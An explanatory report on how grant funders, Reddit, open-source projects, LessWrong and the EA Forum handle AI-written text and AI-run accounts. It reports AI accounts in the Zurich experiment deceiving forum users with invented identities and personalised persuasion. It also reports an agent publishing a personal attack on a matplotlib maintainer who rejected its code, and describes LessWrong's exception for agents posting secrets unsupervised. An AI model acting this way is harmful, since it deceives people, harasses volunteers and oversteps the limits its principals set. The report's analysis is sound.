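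UKRI tells assessors not to consider or speculate about whether an applicant used AI, and promises that declaring it won't affect the assessment. Applicants probably fear that disclosure will count against them, so the promise is a sensible way to encourage honesty, although it is unclear whether assessors can ignore a declaration they have seen.

The ERC accepts that applicants get ideas, summaries and translations from AI or other people, and ERC (2023) does not ask them to disclose this. Its rules for reviewers are the most detailed of the four. ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) bases them on the principles that reviewers must not delegate the evaluation and must keep proposals confidential. Running an LLM on their own computer keeps the proposal confidential, but reviewers still may not use it to summarise the proposal or judge the methods. They also may not have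 AI write a first draft of the review or check whether a finished review has missed an important point.

LLM feedback seems to have made ICLR's 2025 reviews more informative. The ERC gives up some of that benefit by banning reviewers from using LLMs to check for missed points, so that all judgements stay with the reviewer.

The ERC lets reviewers use a secure AI tool to expand their own bullet points into paragraphs, as long as the tool adds no new judgements. It could not check compliance with a detector. Saha and colleagues found that the detector Pangram marks most reviews expanded this way as AI-written, so a reviewer who followed the rule would look much like one who had AI do the whole review.

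### Reviewers who use AI without saying so

The best-known complaints date from 2023, when applicants to the Australian Research Council received assessments that seemed to come from ChatGPT. ARC Tracker, an anonymous social media account that follows the council, publicised them. One contained the words "Regenerate response", the label on a button in ChatGPT at the time. The council then told its assessors not to use generative AI.

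NIH also banned peer reviewers from using generative AI. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) cites confidentiality, because nobody can guarantee where an AI tool sends or stores an application. Every reviewer must sign an agreement not to upload applications or critiques to AI tools. NIH may make exceptions for people who need these tools for accessibility.

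A stray chatbot button label in a critique can identify only the most careless reviewers, and it doesn't show how common using AI to write critiques is. Unlike ICLR's public reviews, grant critiques go only to the funder and the applicant, so an applicant who suspects that AI wrote one has few others to compare it with.

Some reviewers for the ICML conference admitted using LLMs despite a ban, so signed agreements probably don't stop all grant reviewers from using them either. But the practice may be rarer on grant panels, because many panel members have to defend their views in a meeting, which is hard for someone who hasn't read the proposal. NSF's reviewers also count as special government employees, so the confidentiality rules for NSF staff apply to them too.

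Researchers could get better evidence by asking universities for critiques of proposals, as Qian and colleagues did for rejected proposals. Applicants receive these critiques, so a large university could gather thousands from before and after 2023. Analyzing word frequencies on the university's own computers would estimate the AI share without sending confidential text to a detector company. Funders could do this more easily, since they hold all the critiques.

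### Funders' own use of AI

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to rely less on the written proposal and more on the applicant's team and past research. AI would build a profile of each applicant, compare it with the claims in the application and help draw up a shortlist. A convincing plan is much easier to produce with an LLM than a record of ten years of published experiments. But this approach would favour researchers with long records over those just starting. Rees and Wilsdon recognise this danger and call for transparency, which would expose the bias but not remove it.

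UKRI is testing a wider range of options and says it is introducing eight measures from October 2026. These include interviewing applicants for higher-risk awards, having staff reject some applications before review, and making wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a scheme assess each other's proposals. An interview tests whether applicants understand their own plan, whoever wrote it. Distributed review supplies more reviewers as applications increase, though applicants short of time may be tempted to have an LLM read the proposals for them.

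UKRI will also run an AI system on past applications and compare its conclusions with the original decisions. This is a sensible place to start because no applicant can lose a grant in the trial. But past panels made mistakes, and an AI system that always agreed with them would repeat those mistakes. To find out whether AI assessment improves decisions, UKRI would need to track what the funded projects produced, along with the results of rejected projects that found funding elsewhere.

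## What have AI-run accounts done in online debates and open-source projects?

AI-run accounts have argued with strangers on Reddit under invented identities, and one published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The Reddit accounts belonged to researchers linked to the University of Zurich, who reported that the accounts changed people's minds three to six times as often as human users did. The accounts were probably more persuasive than the average commenter, but the data can't support that ratio. More routinely, volunteers on open-source projects lose hours checking AI-written reports and code.

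### The Zurich experiment

r/changemyview is a debating forum on Reddit with nearly four million users. People post an opinion they are willing to reconsider, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts secretly joined in. They posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

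The researchers explained their method in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025):

1. An LLM filtered out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the LLMs saw only the post. In the "personalization" condition, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas.
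3. For personalization, another LLM guessed the poster's attributes from their last 100 posts and comments.
4. The LLMs wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. An LLM judge picked the best one in a knockout tournament.
6. One of the accounts posted the winner, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

Some of the comments contained invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that one account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a third as someone who worked at a domestic violence shelter. The planned prompts allowed the models to make up a persona, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*.

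Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after the forum's moderators released them. They found that 43% made a first-person claim to some identity, such as a profession, an ethnicity or a traumatic experience. This figure is approximate because an LLM classified the comments and the two researchers checked only 100 cases by hand. Some claims were as mild as working in tech, but all were false because an LLM has no job or childhood, and readers had no way to check them.

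### Were the accounts three to six times as persuasive?

The draft gives these results:

| Source of the comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, personalization | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The biggest problem is that the researchers discarded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. Moderators of r/changemyview remove posts whose authors don't reply or seem unwilling to reconsider, so the remaining posts probably had more receptive authors. The researchers don't say in the draft whether they also left deleted posts out of the human figure. If they didn't, the AI accounts probably had a more receptive audience than the human commenters they were compared with.

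The rates in the table imply about 70 deltas on the 478 posts. If the accounts had earned none on the deleted posts, their success rate over all 1,061 would have been just under 7%, or about two and a half times the human rate. The overall totals give a similar rate of 7.7%, from 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. This may understate the success rate of the comments people could see, because Reddit had hidden some of the accounts.

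The human figure is also easy to beat, because it covers every direct reply to a post, including one-line replies and those that came after the poster had stopped reading, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The researchers reported that their results held after they controlled for how quickly a comment appeared. They also compared the accounts with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalized comments did better than 99% of these users, and better than 98% of the "experts" among them, who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year. This comparison largely removes the problem of casual commenters, though not that of the deleted posts, and makes it hard to argue that the accounts had no advantage.

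Part of the advantage may have come from the invented life stories, which an honest human commenter can't match. Nearly all the AI comments claimed some kind of authority, whereas earlier studies cited by Jaidka and Ahmed found that most human counter-arguments on the forum claim none. A comparison of human and AI comments from the same discussions would show whether the stories helped the comments earn deltas, but nobody has done one yet.

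Personalization intruded on people's privacy more than any other part of the study, but it seems to have gained the researchers very little over simply answering the post. The difference between 18.0% and 16.8% is far smaller than either margin of error.

Alpert and Adams (2025) add in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* that the researchers didn't control for bots or trolls, so some of the users they persuaded may have been LLMs. A delta is also a weak measure of a changed mind, because posters can award one for a point they had overlooked, and nobody asked them a month later what they believed.

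### Did nobody notice?

The researchers wrote in the draft that users "never raised concerns" that an AI might have written the comments. They took this as a sign that AI-run accounts could blend into online communities.

Users had little opportunity to raise such concerns, however, because the forum's Rule 3 forbids accusing other users of bad faith. A user who suspected an AI during the experiment was supposed to report it privately, and the researchers would not have seen the report. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that people could discuss the fake accounts without breaking Rule 3 (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*).

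Reddit's systems also caught most of the accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the researchers' original 34 accounts within two weeks. Shadow-banned accounts can still read and post, but nobody else sees what they write. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

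The early loss of most of the accounts doesn't show that Reddit recognised their text as AI-written, because spam filters often react to behaviour, such as a new account posting unusually often. The other 13 accounts lasted for months. Together they posted 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that gets about 7,000 a day, and earned more than 10,000 karma points. The evidence supports the claim that a patient operator can keep some AI-run accounts undetected after losing most of them early, which is narrower than the claim the researchers made.

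### Better evidence on persuasion

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the humans chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The AI systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Their advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, because coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

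In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

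These results are consistent with each other. People on r/changemyview had asked for arguments against their views but didn't know an AI was writing them. Kalla's participants knew they were using a chatbot but had not asked it to persuade them, and it barely did. An undisclosed AI account is therefore likely to have the most influence where people have come to argue, which includes most research forums. The Zurich results are a poor guide to how much the same accounts would influence people who are just scrolling past.

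### The dispute over the study

In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators about the experiment and admitted that it had broken the forum's ban on undisclosed AI content. They argued that the subject's importance justified this. They also said people had to be unaware for the study to work, since nobody will be told about a real manipulation campaign beforehand.

The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. They complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. They objected, among other things, that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their ethics application to personalized ones without going back to the ethics committee. The moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April.

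The researchers are right that an offline copy can't show how unaware people respond in a live discussion, but they could have recruited volunteers and hidden only the purpose of the study. Kalla's experiment shows that this can work, as his participants presumably agreed to try a chatbot without learning what it would argue for. The study would have been less realistic, but it would not have involved a community that had explicitly prohibited what the researchers did. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. Losing that trust harms everyone who uses the forum, including people who never encountered one of the accounts.

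The safeguards also look weaker than the researchers suggested. The researchers falsely told the LLMs that users had given informed consent, and told them not to worry about ethics or privacy. Despite the manual review for harmful content, The Decoder found a comment arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

The university's ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024 and called this part of it "exceptionally challenging". It gave the researchers non-binding advice to tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the committee formally warned the lead researcher, but it thought the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. It also promised to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments. The university later shifted its position, saying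 that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that responsibility lay with the researchers, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish and said they would stop using the data. They have never made their names public, citing fear of reprisals. Forum members who had told an AI account about their lives therefore never learned who had read its replies before they were posted.

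### An agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026 the people who maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, dealt with an account that hardly hid what it was. It called itself MJ Rathbun, and the events went as follows:

1. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, wrote up a small possible speed improvement and labelled it "Good first issue", which marks easy tasks for newcomers.
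2. The account submitted code for it. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought the code was clearly AI-generated, and the profile had the crustacean emoji popular with users of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.
3. Shambaugh closed the request, because matplotlib requires a person to be involved in any new code contribution.
4. The agent replied with a link to a blog post, dated 11 February, that accused him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.
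5. The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously some days later. The agent had gone on running for six days after the attack.

Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing and testing the improvement than it would have taken to make it. He did this to give a beginner some practice, and that effort is wasted on an agent. One reader objected that he could have avoided the trouble by judging the code instead of its author, since the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to include anyway. That objection is fair for this one request, but if maintainers have to review every agent's code on its merits before they can refuse it, the rule no longer saves them any time.

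Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly from people who had read its post but not the original discussion. This is his impression, and nobody has counted the comments. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to him that it later admitted AI had fabricated.

### Who was responsible?

The operator said they had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. According to Shambaugh's account, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Its operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why they left it running after the attack.

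The operator denied telling the agent to write the post and said they had not read it before it appeared. Shambaugh found that the account had been active for 59 hours straight around that time, so a person was probably not typing each step. But the operator could have prompted the post with one short instruction, and the activity log can't rule that out. The agent's personality file included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. OpenClaw lets both the operator and the agent edit this file, so it isn't clear who wrote those lines.

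Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether the operator asked for the attack or the agent acted unprompted, because anyone could now run a hundred such agents to harass people without being traced. That is true for someone in his position, but the difference matters for what the case shows about AI. Either a person used a tool to bully a volunteer, or an agent with a few lines in its instructions about standing its ground retaliated against someone who had got in its way. An anonymous operator facing public anger has a strong reason to claim that the agent acted unprompted, so the case is weak evidence that agents do this on their own.

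A label would not have helped Shambaugh, because he already knew MJ Rathbun was an AI. He didn't know whom to ask to switch it off. Disclosing that an AI wrote something is separate from disclosing who is responsible for it. When a researcher posts an LLM's draft under her own name without saying so, readers don't know about the AI but can still hold her to account. The Zurich accounts disclosed neither the use of AI nor who was responsible.

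### The cost to volunteers

Attacks by agents are rare. AI-written reports of security flaws that don't exist are more common and better documented. In 2019, curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, began paying people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's reports were AI "slop" and that only about 5% of all reports were genuine, down from more than 15% in earlier years.

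Each report took three or four members of a seven-person security team between half an hour and three hours. At two reports a week, the team spent a combined 3 to 24 hours a week on them, nearly all of it on false alarms.

The obvious slop can't explain the whole decline. If 15 of a project's 100 reports are genuine and 25 slop reports are added, slop makes up a fifth of the new total, but the genuine share falls only to 12%. Either many of the other bad reports also came from people whose AI use was less obvious, or careless human reports increased too.

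curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after confirming 87 flaws and paying out more than $100,000. This took away the reason to send in speculative reports, and like arXiv's limit on submissions it didn't require anyone to work out who had written what. It also removed the reward for careful researchers.

In 2025 Stenberg welcomed a list of suspected bugs that a researcher had found with AI tools, and curl fixed dozens of them. By April 2026, he wrote, low-quality AI reports had mostly been replaced by a large number of good reports, which took him hours every day. The good reports make users safer, but the volunteers still have too much to read.

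Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers from ChatGPT in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. It did so because the answers looked plausible but were often wrong, and took far longer to check than to post. Volunteer moderators removed thousands of them. In May 2023 the company told the moderators to stop removing posts and suspending users merely because the writing seemed AI-generated. It believed they were punishing too many innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what evidence would justify removing a post.

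Detectors were poor in early 2023, so the company had a good case against relying on them. But if moderators can't act on suspicion, they can enforce the ban only against people who confess or carelessly paste AI output. ICML's organisers later had much the same difficulty with reviewers.

### Bans, labels and named people

Some technical communities now ban AI text, some ask for a label, and some mainly want a person to take responsibility for it.

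| Community | AI use | Who answers for a contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linux kernel | Allowed, with a tag naming the AI tool | A person, who must sign off each change under a known identity |
| matplotlib | Allowed in code if a person is involved | The person involved |
| Gentoo Linux | Banned in contributions since April 2024 | The contributor |
| Hacker News | No AI-generated or AI-edited comments | The account holder, often under a pseudonym |
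| English Wikipedia | No LLM-written article text since March 2026, except for translation and light edits to one's own writing | The editor, or a declared operator for an approved bot |
| DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning data work | Allowed for answers if labelled, but no AI-run accounts | The person who posts |

Bans suit communities whose main purpose is conversation. DataTalks.Club's *Using AI tools* explains that the community prefers an honest human answer with a mistake to a polished AI one. r/changemyview takes the same view, but the Zurich researchers knew about its ban and went ahead anyway. A ban gives moderators clear grounds to remove an AI account but does little to help them find one.

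Labels are most useful when the contributor is honest and the reader can act on the information. Someone who learns that an answer came from ChatGPT can run the code before trusting it. Maintainers can also use the kernel's tag to check later whether changes made with a particular tool caused more bugs.

The kernel's sign-off goes further, because it is a legal statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and the kernel's rules bar an AI from making it. Under those rules, MJ Rathbun could not have signed, and its operator could have done so only by attaching a known identity to whatever the agent did. Wikipedia has long had a similar rule, which requires automated accounts to have approval and an operator whom other editors can contact. Wikipedia's rule seems the best fit for agents in general, including those that now post on LessWrong and the EA Forum, because it doesn't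 depend on telling AI text from human text.

A person can still sign for fifty AI-written changes in a day without understanding any of them, and the maintainers have to read all fifty. Projects can respond by ignoring that person, but this works only if it is hard to come back under another name, and opening a new account on GitHub, as on Reddit, takes a few minutes.

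## How have AI safety forums responded to AI-written posts?

LessWrong and the EA Forum both allow some AI-written text. On LessWrong, authors must mark AI-written passages, and software rejects posts that seem to contain too much unmarked AI text. The EA Forum publishes such posts with a label. Most of the AI text comes from newcomers. In 2026 a detector flagged 74% of a sample of new users' submissions to LessWrong, compared with 6% of established users' posts.

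### Where AI safety researchers publish

Much AI safety research appears on forums before it reaches a journal or conference, and some never reaches one. Neel Nanda, for example, used LessWrong to publish a plan for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside AI models) and a guide for people who want to enter the field. Forum readers do much of the reviewing through comments and karma votes. The more time they spend on plausible but empty posts, the less they have for finding errors in good ones.

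The Alignment Forum doesn't seem to have its own rules on AI-written text. It is a smaller site for technical work on alignment, or making AI systems behave as people intend. LessWrong's team runs it, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Only approved members can post there directly, and one researcher found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than to get a post accepted there. Newcomers mostly go to LessWrong or the EA Forum, where anyone can register.

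### How much AI text arrives

In mid-2025 the LessWrong moderator Raemon estimated in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent" process they had discovered while talking to an LLM. Another moderator counted an average of about 8 a day, up from less than 1 earlier. These posts were only part of the AI text submitted. Moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning, and Raemon's impression was that they rejected more than half, probably more than three-quarters, for AI slop.

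About eight months later, Raemon was seeing fewer submissions about awakened chatbots and more reports of machine-learning experiments that people had run with ChatGPT over several months. These reports used the right technical vocabulary but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate.

The best figures come from *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty* (Ruby, 2026), by a member of LessWrong's team. Ruby ran Pangram on 80 posts by new users and 80 by established users from each year. The share flagged among new users' posts rose from 16% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, which is far too large a change to be chance. Among established users' posts it rose from 3% to 6%, or from about two posts to five, which could easily be chance.

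The EA Forum's moderators don't seem to have published comparable counts. In the second half of 2026, a daily reader complained that long, vaguely titled posts by brand-new users were crowding the forum's list of new posts, and thought most of them were fully AI-written, with no human thought behind them. The reader went through one day's 14 posts and wrote that nearly every day was like that.

The reader also thought that bots were signing up and posting on their own. This is one person's impression, and someone who pastes a chatbot's essay into a new account produces the same kind of post. At LessWrong, some newcomers who submitted AI text said they were people helping Claude publish. The EA Forum's staff could check how and when the accounts registered, but readers can't see those records.

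### LessWrong's first rules

LessWrong published a policy on AI writing in March 2025. Authors could use AI as an assistant if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and left out anything they hadn't verified or didn't understand. As a rough guideline, they were expected to spend at least one minute per 50 words, though moderators had no way to check this. That is 30 minutes for a 1,500-word post, or about five times as long as it takes to read.

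Authors could also put unedited AI text in a labelled, collapsed section, as long as the post made sense without it. First-time writers are not allowed to use any AI text, according to a note at the top of the policy. The moderators may have added this note later.

A comment under LessWrong's policy explains the moderators' main worry. Someone has to check even the AI-written posts that turn out to be true, and LLMs let many people submit posts they haven't checked themselves. Some of the AI text was about as good as the worst quarter of existing posts, but the commenter thought that quarter was already below the site's desired standard. One moderator linked to 12 obviously AI-written posts from the previous 12 hours and invited a critic to read them all and look for merit.

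Authors also had to avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. A year later, LessWrong's team wrote that this had amounted to a ban on using LLMs for writing, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and "very inconsistently on existing users". Enforcement probably differed because moderators review newcomers' first contributions, while approved users' posts appear without review.

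### Marked blocks and automatic rejection

In March 2026 LessWrong introduced a new type of text block with the name of an AI model at the top. Authors must put the following in it:

- text that an LLM wrote, even if a person then edited it
- text that a person wrote and an LLM substantially edited.

Authors don't need a block for code, for lightly edited text, or for facts and arguments they found with an LLM's help but wrote up themselves.

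Software now checks approved users' posts as well as newcomers', and rejects any that score above a threshold for AI text outside the blocks. The team also lowered the threshold. Moderators are unlikely to approve a newcomer's first post if it is mostly AI text, even if that text is in a block.

The team's only definition of the boundary between light and substantial editing in the announcement is "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, a moderator put it somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. Copying whole phrases from an LLM counts as AI text, but adopting a useful term from one doesn't.

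The exemption for research leaves out facts supplied by LLMs, which some readers think are a more serious problem than AI prose. LessWrong's moderators had selected a post on solar storms for wider circulation, and its author had used LLMs in the research. Another user showed the post to an expert, who thought its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the selection then wrote that the post had more errors than they would have wanted, but that its central argument was probably still sound and most complaints about the LLM research missed the point. In response to the new rules, one commenter wrote that it mattered far more to know whether an LLM had supplied a post's facts than whether it had supplied the words. Another answered that the problem was ordinary bad research, like relying on a poor search result.

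Many readers also had trouble seeing the new blocks, which differ from normal text mainly in typeface. One reader nearly accused the announcement of breaking its own rule before noticing that its AI-written part was in a block. A moderator defended the subtle design, arguing that a conspicuous block would discourage authors from using it and that readers only needed to be able to check where a passage came from when they wanted to. That is a reasonable compromise for people who read closely, but those who skim may mistake the AI's statements for the author's.

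### Does the software reject innocent authors?

A newcomer to LessWrong objected that three of their own papers, which no AI had written or edited, were flagged by detectors with scores of 55% to 70%. The newcomer argued that people who write the carefully structured prose that LessWrong values are the most likely to be wrongly flagged.

Those scores came from QuillBot and GPTZero, while LessWrong relies on Pangram. Ruby tested Pangram on 1,226 passages that 658 LessWrong authors had written before 2020, choosing passages that seemed likely to trigger false positives. Pangram flagged none of them, and none of another 631 passages from 2020 to 2022.

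The test found no errors in 1,226 passages, so the false positive rate is probably below 0.25%. If that limit applies to whole posts today, fewer than one in 1,000 flags on new users' submissions would be wrong, because so many are AI-written. For established users, up to about one flag in 25 could be wrong, because Pangram flags far fewer of their posts. Like the other tests, this one used old texts, and the error rate could be higher on current writing, so authors still need a way to appeal. Still, the risk to an honest newcomer is much smaller than the objection suggests.

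In 2025 a LessWrong moderator expected that within months people would no longer be able to recognise AI text. Detection software has remained more accurate than the moderator expected human judges to be, at least when people don't try to evade it.

### AI agents

LessWrong lets an AI agent write and submit a post, but in nearly all cases the agent must work with a person. That person must put substantial thought, effort and time into the text and vouch for it, and the primary author must be an existing human account. This gives readers someone to hold responsible, as does Wikipedia's rule that each bot must have an operator.

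There is one exception, which the policy addresses directly to AI agents. An agent may submit a post without a human collaborator if it meets two conditions:

1. It has information that is not widely known.
2. It has a carefully considered belief that publishing the information will "substantially increase the probability of a good future for humanity".

It may do so even if someone wants the information kept secret. The exception is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy of itself, if it is at or beyond the limit of what most experts think AI can do, and if the public doesn't know it exists. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator. The March 2026 changes left all of this in place.

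The conditions seem to describe a whistleblower inside an AI company. An agent that knew its developer was hiding a dangerous system could report it on the forum. Some readers wanted a wider exception. One argued that agents should also be able to post to help AI systems or animals, because allowing only posts that help humans would be unfair in the same way as letting women speak only when it helps men. Another replied that many people care about animals and AI systems, so posts that help them also benefit humanity.

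A genuine case would be much harder to recognise. Raemon describes two new users in one week who asked for help posting a philosophical text because Claude had told them it needed to talk to its creators. Raemon was fairly confident that both cases were role-play, but thought an LLM might really try this in the not-too-distant future. An LLM playing a whistleblower could sincerely claim to meet every condition, so the moderators would have to check the information itself, for example by asking for documents that an outsider could confirm. It is unclear whether any agent has used the exception.

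An agent with no human partner would also have to get its text past the software that rejects AI writing. Contacting a moderator first would be safer. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* publicly lists rejected submissions with reasons such as "No LLM generated, heavily assisted/co-written, or otherwise reliant work", so a rejected disclosure might not disappear completely, but few people would look for one there.

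### The EA Forum's move to automatic labels

In spring 2026 the EA Forum began requiring authors to disclose at the top of a post if an LLM had written much of it. Its moderators considered a ban but rejected it because some authors found LLMs very helpful and some readers didn't mind AI text. They also decided against relying on votes alone, because some AI-written posts look worth reading at first but contain only a few bullet points' worth of ideas.

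The disclosure rule lasted only a few months. The moderators dropped it on 3 July because people disclosed at the wrong times, according to EA Forum (2026). Some authors who had used no AI, or had used it only for research, added disclosures they didn't need. Others posted low-effort AI text under a statement that they had substantially edited it and endorsed it.

The moderators had been using Pangram privately to decide who needed to disclose, and found it "remarkably accurate". The site now runs Pangram on every new post and labels the post "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or leaves it unlabeled. The moderators chose broad bands so that the labels don't depend on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors can save a draft to see its likely label, and can ask the moderators to change it. The forum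 doesn't label comments or short posts called quick takes, but asks authors to disclose AI writing there.

Automatic labels largely remove the disadvantage of disclosing AI use. Under the old rule, authors who admitted using AI were more likely to lose readers than those who kept quiet. Now both get the same label if Pangram gives their posts the same score. But the labels can't show whether the ideas came from a person, and authors can avoid a label by rewriting AI text until Pangram no longer detects it.

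The reader who complained about AI-written posts thought labels weren't enough, and wanted the forum to delete the posts or at least show the label in the list of new posts. The second request seems easy to justify, since readers otherwise lose time opening a post to find out that it is AI-written. EA Forum moderators were also considering an option to filter out such posts, which would help even more.

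Deleting AI-written posts would also keep some good ones off the forum. One user who works more than 60 hours a week replied that many of their ideas would never become posts without several rounds of work with Claude or ChatGPT. They had belonged to the community for about six years and now felt alienated from it. The head of the team that runs the forum cited two authors who had dictated their detailed thoughts to an LLM and produced a good post that they might otherwise never have written. The team sometimes moves poor AI-written posts off the front page, but it decides case by case.

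### Are useful posts stigmatised?

Neel Nanda made a similar objection to the new rules at LessWrong. On his first reading, he would have had to mark several of his popular posts as AI text because an LLM had helped substantially with the writing. He expected readers to take a marked block as a sign of slop and skip it. He wrote that he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than mark them. He suggested that authors choose from a range of tags showing how much an LLM had helped.

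A moderator replied that a tag saying a post was half AI-written wouldn't serve the purpose of the rules. LessWrong posts often contain statements such as "I was surprised by X", which readers need to be able to take as the author's own testimony. If an LLM made up some of these experiences and the author had others, a label for the whole post wouldn't show which experiences were real.

The moderators relented on Nanda's own posts. He dictates a full draft, gives the recording to Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. One moderator ruled that transcription with light editing is allowed, and another found that all four posts he linked scored 0.0 on the site's detector. Authors who have used more AI editing but stand behind every sentence can ask the moderators for permission to leave out the block.

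Critics noticed that this differed slightly from the written policy. One concluded that Nanda was being held to a different rule because his work had earned it. Another complained that enforcement would depend on a moderator's sense of what sounds like AI. Both complaints have some merit, since an established researcher can get a ruling in the comments within hours, while a newcomer who works the same way may get only an automatic rejection.

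The moderators think authors judge their own AI text badly, so they don't leave the decision to authors. In one example, from a discussion on Raemon's page, a commenter argued that an "AI-written" label was the wrong test of quality. The commenter then posted a version of the same comment written by Claude Opus 4.6, saying they should have posted that instead, in a tenth of the time. Raemon found the AI version contentless, and another reader found it less interesting than the original.

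After rereading it carefully, the commenter agreed and changed their mind about the label. The text had seemed good enough at first glance that they forgot to criticise it as they would their own writing. This is a single case, but it shows that someone who has already thought about the problem can still make the mistake.

Some forum users have reported benefits from AI-assisted writing. One LessWrong commenter wrote that posts by Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who writes with LLMs, had almost always been very valuable to them. An EA Forum author showed how combining the best parts of a human draft and Claude's version had improved a short story, but thought LLMs were least useful for conveying exactly how confident someone was. LessWrong's moderators care most about conveying confidence precisely, so the two forums' different rules may partly reflect different aims.

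### Automated alignment research

Some users worry that the rules will drive away people who use AI to do alignment research. One LessWrong commenter argued that researchers should only have to guide an LLM to a good result, but would also have to persuade people to read it when it carried the same label as slop. The commenter thought nobody would spend weeks on such a project if the post ended up grouped with naive AI output.

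A LessWrong moderator answered that the site's posting rules don't restrict research. The moderator said LLMs had probably done much of the work behind a recent experimental paper on the site, which was fine because a person had written the post. An expert could check an AI-generated result and write it up, or use their reputation to draw attention to it, with little extra effort. The moderator also thought that LLMs could not yet do useful alignment research with almost no human help. When they could, they would probably do so first at AI companies, and LessWrong would have to rethink much more than its posting rules.

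The commenter wasn't satisfied, because academics outside the companies were already automating papers. They proposed giving trusted users a sort of credit account for AI-written posts, which users would lose if the posts turned out to be bad. Authors would then risk their reputation on AI-written posts, as they already do on the site when they write posts themselves. This would help users with long records more than unknown outsiders, though outsiders also have the most trouble under the current rules.

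For now the moderator has the stronger argument. Writing up a result takes little time compared with weeks of research, and the author learns whether they understand it. But this holds only if one person can keep up with the results. As AI systems do more research with less supervision, the person writing the post may become the slowest part of the process, and LessWrong's rule would then delay publication more than it did in March 2026.

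One commenter on Raemon's page pointed out that LessWrong has accepted weaker posts from students because feedback helps them improve. If large numbers of AI-written posts reach the same standard, they could crowd out the students without anyone learning from the comments. A rule based on quality alone would not prevent this. The commenter suggested a separate channel for student work and a higher standard for everything else.

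### A dictated draft under both sets of rules

Suppose a researcher talks into her phone for 20 minutes about an experiment she has run. An LLM turns the recording into a 1,500-word post, and she spends 15 minutes editing it. The LLM might remove hesitations and move a section, or it might rewrite most of the sentences and add two paragraphs of explanation.

| Where and when she posts | Light clean-up | Heavy rewrite |
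| --- | --- | --- |
| LessWrong, 2025 rules | Allowed if she vouches for it, though 15 minutes of editing is less than the 30-minute guideline | The same, but moderators may object to the style |
| LessWrong since March 2026, established user | No block needed | Needs a block, or a moderator's permission to leave it out |
| LessWrong, first post | Moderators decide | Moderators will probably reject it |
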